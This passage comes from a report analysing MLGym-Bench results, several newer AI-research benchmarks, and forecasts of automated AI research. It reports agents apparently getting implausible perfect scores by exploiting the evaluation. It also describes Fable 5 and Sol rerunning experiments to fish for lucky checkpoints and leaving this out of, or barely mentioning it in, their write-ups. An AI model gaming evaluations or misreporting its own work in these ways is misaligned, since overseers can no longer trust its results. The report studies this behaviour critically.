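| CIFAR-10 | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.667 | 0.243 → 0.667 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.000 → 0.000 | 0.000 → 0.672 | 0.000 → 0.977 |
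| MS-COCO | 0.008 → 0.280 | 0.323 → 0.535 | 0.297 → 0.760 |
| MNLI | 0.834 → 0.537 | 0.000 → 0.766 | 0.557 → 0.735 |
| Language modelling | 4.924 → 4.922 | 4.931 → 4.919 | 4.931 → 4.917 |
| House prices | 0.596 → 0.880 | 0.899 → 0.914 | 0.908 → 0.918 |
| MetaMaze | 0.000 → 21.203 | 8.327 → 21.800 | 5.394 → 21.433 |
| Mountain Car | 0.000 → 49.830 | 16.240 → 52.050 | 29.321 → 50.940 |
| Breakout | 0.000 → 41.233 | 0.000 → 29.970 | 48.137 → 39.793 |
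| 3-SAT | not given → 13.740 | 13.663 → 13.930 | 11.620 → 12.920 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 2.629 → 3.388 | 2.624 → 2.635 | 2.633 → 2.638 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 1.445 → 1.804 | 1.445 → 1.759 | 1.446 → 1.870 |
| Colonel Blotto | 0.208 → 0.662 | 0.096 → 0.334 | 0.340 → 0.111 |

Training most clearly improved reliability. The 8-billion-parameter model produced a valid solution in 21 of its 39 runs before training and 38 after, and the 14-billion model went from 29 to 38. Much of this improvement may come from learning to run the supplied code and submit the result. For example, the trained 4-billion model scored 0.880 on house prices in all three runs, exactly the baseline's score.

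Training sometimes worsened results on tasks where the untrained models already produced valid solutions. The 4-billion-parameter model's score on MNLI fell from 0.834 to 0.537, and the 14-billion-parameter model did worse on Breakout, 3-SAT and Colonel Blotto.

Several of the largest gains are not credible as machine learning results. On CIFAR-10, the trained 8-billion and 14-billion-parameter models each averaged 0.667 over three runs, one of which was invalid and counted as zero. Accuracy cannot exceed 1, so both valid runs must have scored 1.000. The 14-billion model's captioning results are consistent with two perfect BLEU scores and one near the baseline, and a perfect score would require captions that reproduce the reference wording. The agents probably obtained the answers or exploited the evaluation, as with the perfect scores in the paper's other experiments. These runs are part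 of the main results, so they probably inflate the AUP gains of the two larger models.

The 4-billion-parameter model had no valid runs on either image classification task, and its game scores are odd. It averaged 3.388 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where neither the untrained models nor the leading models of 2025 averaged more than about 2.63. Another model in the same paper averaged exactly 5. Under the game's usual payoffs, that would require the opponent to cooperate in every round while the agent defected, even though MLGym's opponent moves partly at random.

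In the first version of their paper, Cai and Behl acknowledged that they could not tell whether the models had become better at research or more familiar with MLGym's format, which their generated tasks share. The revised version adds a test on MLAgentBench, which is older and has its own setup. The mean normalized score on that benchmark rose from 0.044 to 0.215 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.126 to 0.420 for the 14-billion-parameter model. This suggests that some of the training carries over, although the 8-billion-parameter model's scores ranged from 0 to 0.425 across three evaluation runs.

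### Comparing later scores with those of 2025

AUP depends on which models are compared, so the values in *ML-AutoResearch* are not comparable with those from 2025. The untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's AUP ranges from 0.904 to 1.082 across the paper's tables, so it would rank below or above GPT-4o, which scored 1.000, depending on the table used.

Some raw scores can't be compared directly with those from 2025 either. The table lists a language modelling loss of 4.931 for the 14-billion-parameter model before training, although the model had no valid run. This is presumably the unmodified baseline's loss on the researchers' hardware, compared with 4.673 in 2025. After training, the model's loss was 4.917, slightly better than 4.931 but worse than the 2025 baseline.

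Game rewards depend less on hardware, so they allow a more informative comparison. The untrained 4-billion-parameter model averaged 1.445 in Battle of the Sexes and 2.629 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both within 0.001 of o1-preview's best attempts. A small open-weight model could therefore match the strongest model of the 2025 experiment on two of the thirteen tasks.

Cai and Behl also ran GPT-5 and GPT-4o on MLGym-Bench, but they published the results only as charts, without the underlying numbers. GPT-5 appears to be the most recent frontier model with a published result on the benchmark. No scores for the leading models of 2026 have been found.

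No published work has trained a model with reinforcement learning in MLGym, although the Gym interface exists largely to make such training easy. *AI Scientist via Synthetic Task Scaling* names two obstacles: a single run can include long GPU training jobs, and final rewards differ greatly in scale between tasks. An average CIFAR-10 run took four hours in 2025, so a thousand practice runs on that task alone would need about 4,000 GPU-hours.

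## What the results say about forecasts of automated AI research

Forecasts of automated AI research try to say when AI systems will do the work of AI researchers with little or no human help. MLGym-Bench covers one part of that work, and Nathani and colleagues were explicit about which part. They proposed six capability levels for research agents:

| Level | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 0. Reproduction | Reproduce existing papers, with or without the original code |
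| 1. Baseline improvement | Improve a given baseline that is not state of the art |
| 2. State of the art | Match the best known result from a task description and earlier literature, without seeing the paper or code behind that result |
| 3. Novel contribution | Devise a method that sets new records on several benchmarks and merits publication at a top conference |
| 4. Groundbreaking contribution | Identify key research questions and do work that merits an oral presentation or best paper award |
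| 5. Long-term agenda | Choose questions and keep making discoveries for weeks, months or years, up to the standard of a Nobel or Turing prize |

MLGym-Bench tests only Level 1.

The order of the levels is debatable. Reproducing a recent paper without its code can be much harder than improving a weak baseline, which may take only a better learning rate. The definitions also leave out reliability. An agent that matches the state of the art in one run and fails in fourteen others has in one sense reached Level 2, but a laboratory could not depend on it.

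### Better hyperparameters, no new methods

Nathani and colleagues report that models usually beat the MLGym baselines by finding better hyperparameters, but produced no novel hypotheses, algorithms or architectures, and no substantial improvements.

The MLGym paper gives much less evidence for its claim that the agents didn't produce new algorithms or architectures than it does for their scores. It counts the agents' actions and errors but doesn't classify their changes by novelty. An action count might show that an agent edited a file 14 times, but not whether itSet a new learning rate or wrote a new network.

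The description also fits some tasks badly. On 3-SAT and the three games, the agent writes a rule or a strategy, so there is little to tune. An agent that beat the baseline on these tasks probably wrote a different algorithm, though perhaps a textbook one. On CIFAR-10, Claude 3.5 Sonnet eliminated about four fifths of the baseline's errors, so "no substantial improvements" makes sense only in comparison with the best published methods.

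The experiment gave agents little reason to invent new methods, because only the score counted and tuning is an easy way to improve a weak baseline. They also couldn't search the literature and saw only their last five interactions. The absence of new methods under these conditions is weak evidence that the models couldn't produce them.

Later work nonetheless suggests that the finding was right. *MLS-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark with 140 tasks in 12 domains, requires agents to improve one component of a machine learning system and show that the improvement holds in other settings and at other scales. *MLS-Bench* found that agents were still far from reliably surpassing human-designed methods, and that tuning was easier for them than inventing a method.

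### What a forecaster can infer

The February 2025 results show that language models could already carry out the basic cycle of machine learning work. Given working code, a clear metric and four tries, they could edit a program, train a model and improve its score. Automated research requires this ability, but several features of the benchmark limit what else forecasters can conclude from the results.

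MLGym's runs averaged between half an hour and four hours. In describing RE-Bench, Nathani and colleagues cite results that show why length matters. With two hours per task, the best agents scored four times as high as human experts. With eight hours the experts were narrowly ahead, and with 32 hours they scored twice as high as the top agent. A benchmark with only the two-hour condition would have suggested that agents had overtaken the experts. Those agents are from 2024, and current ones can work for much longer.

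The tasks are also old. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) criticises MLGym because models have probably seen solutions to its tasks in their training data. CIFAR-10 has been a standard exercise for over a decade, so an agent that does well on it may be remembering a known solution. The paper also criticises MLGym for its lack of human baselines.

The most widely used method for extrapolating AI progress can't be applied to MLGym because the benchmark lacks the necessary human data. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), from METR, introduced the 50% time horizon, which is how long people typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. To put MLGym on this scale, someone would have to time engineers on its tasks and decide what score counts as success. AUP can't replace the time horizon because a model's AUP depends on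 which other models it is compared with.

### MLGym-Bench as a safety measure

Nathani and colleagues proposed using MLGym-Bench to measure model autonomy in the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These frameworks set capability thresholds and specify the precautions a company should take when a model reaches one.

The 2025 version of the benchmark is poorly suited to this purpose, because a threshold needs a score with a fixed meaning and AUP doesn't have one. A high score would also be little cause for alarm, since Level 1 is far below the ability to replace researchers. A low score could be more useful as evidence that a model lacks even the basic skills, but frontier models in 2026 are unlikely to score low.

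In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its Time Horizon 1.1 suite of software tasks (METR, 2026). OpenAI also gave METR access to the model's raw reasoning. METR cautioned that the measurement depended heavily on how it treated the runs, so even a test that includes human completion times doesn't give a clear threshold.

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of AI research. Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks Anthropic appears to have crossed it already, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems). Cotra drew on a METR investigation of the pace of progress inside the company, and a score on MLGym's thirteen small tasks couldn't have settled whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold.

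### ResearchGym

Three newer tests compare agents with strong human work. ResearchGym comes closest to Level 2. Garikaparthi and colleagues selected five of the 1,387 papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025. They removed the new method from each paper's code and kept the data, the evaluation scripts and the older methods the paper used as baselines. The agent has up to 24 hours on one GPU to find a better method. Its normalized performance is its score divided by the withheld method's score, so 1.0 means it matched the human researchers.

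An agent powered by GPT-5 attempted each of the five tasks three times. It beat the baseline in one of the 15 runs, by 11.5%, and completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. Its performance levelled off after about nine hours. Many runs failed because the agent managed time badly, held on to weak hypotheses or lost track of parallel experiments. Yet the one successful run surpassed the human solution from a spotlight paper at ICML 2025, one of the main machine learning conferences. Anthropic's Claude Code with Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.2 showed a similar gap between their best and usual work.

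In MLGym, by contrast, models beat the baseline in 56 of 65 model-task pairs. MLGym counts the best of four runs, which accounts for part of the difference from ResearchGym. Most of the rest probably arises because ResearchGym's baselines are serious published methods.

One success in 15 is a small sample. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate would extend from 0.2% to 32%. Even a low rate could matter where a computer can check the result. At a success rate of 1 in 15, the chance of at least one success in 50 runs is

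1 − (14/15)⁵⁰ = 0.97

and at ResearchGym's budget of $10 to $20 per run, those runs would cost at most $1,000. This calculation assumes that every run has the same chance. The only success came on one of five tasks, and more runs might never solve the other four.

### InnovationEval

The research group Epoch AI designed InnovationEval to test whether an agent can make a specific discovery on its own. In the first version, described in Owen and Bye's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), the agent has to invent a technique for post-training, the stage that follows a language model's initial training on text. Its technique is compared with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted this without having seen the SDPO paper. Each had no internet access but could use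 3,000 GPU-hours, roughly a hundred times what one pass through most of MLGym's tasks takes.

On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over the baseline. But its method slowed training, and the 35% includes gains that the evaluators ruled out of scope. Counting only the in-scope gains, at equal training time, Sol achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Those gains also seem to have come from Sol's knowledge of existing methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

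Fable 5 and Sol both reran nearly identical experiments so that luck would produce a higher score. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol left them out of its own. Owen and Bye caught this by reading the transcripts. MLGym's best-attempt score would have counted the lucky reruns as progress. The perfect scores in *ML-AutoResearch* also suggest that people need to inspect what an agent did. This takes researchers' time, which reduces how much an agent can speed up their work.

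Newer models that had probably seen SDPO in training still didn't match it. GPT-6 Astra came closest, with a method derived from a partial reimplementation. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. These failures suggest that agents have trouble both finding ideas and carrying them out. But InnovationEval has only one target discovery so far, and SDPO may be unusually hard or easy to find. Owen and Bye stress that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier.

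### Mini-Frontier-Lab

Meta's FAIR research group, where several of MLGym's authors worked, released a much larger test called Mini-Frontier-Lab with four universities on 6 December 2026. *Meta Hands AI Agents the Keys to an AI Lab* (Faisal, 2026) describes 29 tasks that cover the work of a language-model laboratory, from pretraining a model to serving a finished assistant. Each task runs for three to fourteen hours on eight high-end Nvidia GPUs.

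Eight agents attempted every task twice, for 464 trials. Only five trials reached the standard set by human experts. Fable 5.2 was responsible for two of them, which gives it the highest pass rate:

2 ÷ 58 = 3.4%

GPT-6.2 Astra, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol passed once each. One lucky trial could change this order.

A second measure gives a fuller picture. It calculates how much of the distance between the starting point and the expert standard an agent covered:

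gap closed = (agent's score − starting score) ÷ (expert score − starting score)

On average, GPT-6.2 Astra closed 43.7% of the gap, Fable 5.2 closed 40.4% and Opus 5.5 closed 40.0%. This measure avoids the main weakness of AUP, because the expert score stays the same when new models enter the comparison. MLGym could adopt it if someone obtained expert scores for its tasks.

In a separate challenge, agents had about 54 hours to train a chat model from random weights. Five of the seven that tried produced a working model. None of the five showed any ability on a test of agent skills, but to build them, the agents had to connect many steps that MLGym tests one at a time.

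### Evidence from real research work

METR's latest measurements look more favourable to forecasts that AI research will be automated soon. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, a month after MLGym's release, and now reaches 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers. On coding and optimization tasks, which most resemble MLGym's, models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested.

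Models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answer, which may explain the difference. A program can check the results of all thirteen MLGym tasks, but not the choice of a research direction.

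METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the most direct evidence on research speed. Anthropic gave METR internal data on training, computing power and model performance, and let it interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR acknowledges that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

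A doubling of research speed is compatible with a 3.4% pass rate on Mini-Frontier-Lab. The benchmark requires one agent to finish the whole task to an expert's standard, while people at Anthropic can choose the problems, give agents the parts they do well and discard bad results. Anthropic also has unreleased models, which public benchmarks don't cover. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed.

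### A forecast for 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario "AI 2027", shortened its forecast mainly because of METR's report. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. They define this milestone roughly as the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

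METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration at Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues conclude that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Their figure matches 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale:

2^0.8 = 1.74

The same calculation gives 1.2 at the low end of METR's range and 2.4 at the high end. This uncertainty matters because they use the 1.7 to select among the possible futures in their own model. They combine that model with several simpler extrapolations:

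| Method | Date of a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reported gains in labour productivity | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how many research tasks it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the research speed-up per point on a general capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the model's futures that match a 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |

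"Research taste" is skill at choosing which ideas and experiments to pursue. None of these methods uses MLGym scores as a separate input. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, since several rely on information from the same company. Before METR's report, even the most aggressive version of the group's model put the chance of a speed-up this large by November 2026 below 4%. Lifland and colleagues offer possible reasons for the miss but reach no firm conclusion, so the corrected model may have other faults.

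A month earlier, Owen and Bye had judged that AI was still far from automating AI research, though they called its progress exceptionally fast. People who expect a longer wait than the AI Futures Project does can cite Owen and Bye's results, the low pass rate on Mini-Frontier-Lab and the weak results on judgement. Those who expect a short wait can reply that METR estimates Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as before, and that a company can speed up its research without a fully independent agent.

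### Disputed points that MLGym could inform

Forecasters disagree about whether a shortage of computing power for experiments will hold back automated research. If agents need many large experiments to make progress, millions of extra agents would spend much of their time waiting for GPUs. MLGym could provide small-scale evidence, because its users can change the time limit on training. They could give the same agent 10, 40 and 160 minutes per training command, then repeat the test with a stronger agent. If the stronger agent achieved the same score with much less computing power, that would suggest better judgement could partly replace experiments. The result might not hold for frontier training runs, which are vastly larger.

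MLGym might also be useful for measuring research taste. It records every command and score, so a researcher could compare how much two models improve a solution per experiment. The tasks would need stronger baselines, because almost any sensible change improves a weak one. They would also need a hidden test set, so that agents couldn't raise their scores through repeated validation.

MLGym's Gym interface could also help test whether training on some research tasks improves performance on others. In a simple version, researchers would train an agent on the image tasks with reinforcement learning and then test it on 3-SAT. It would be harder to test whether such training improves work that no program can score, and MLGym has no tasks of that kind.
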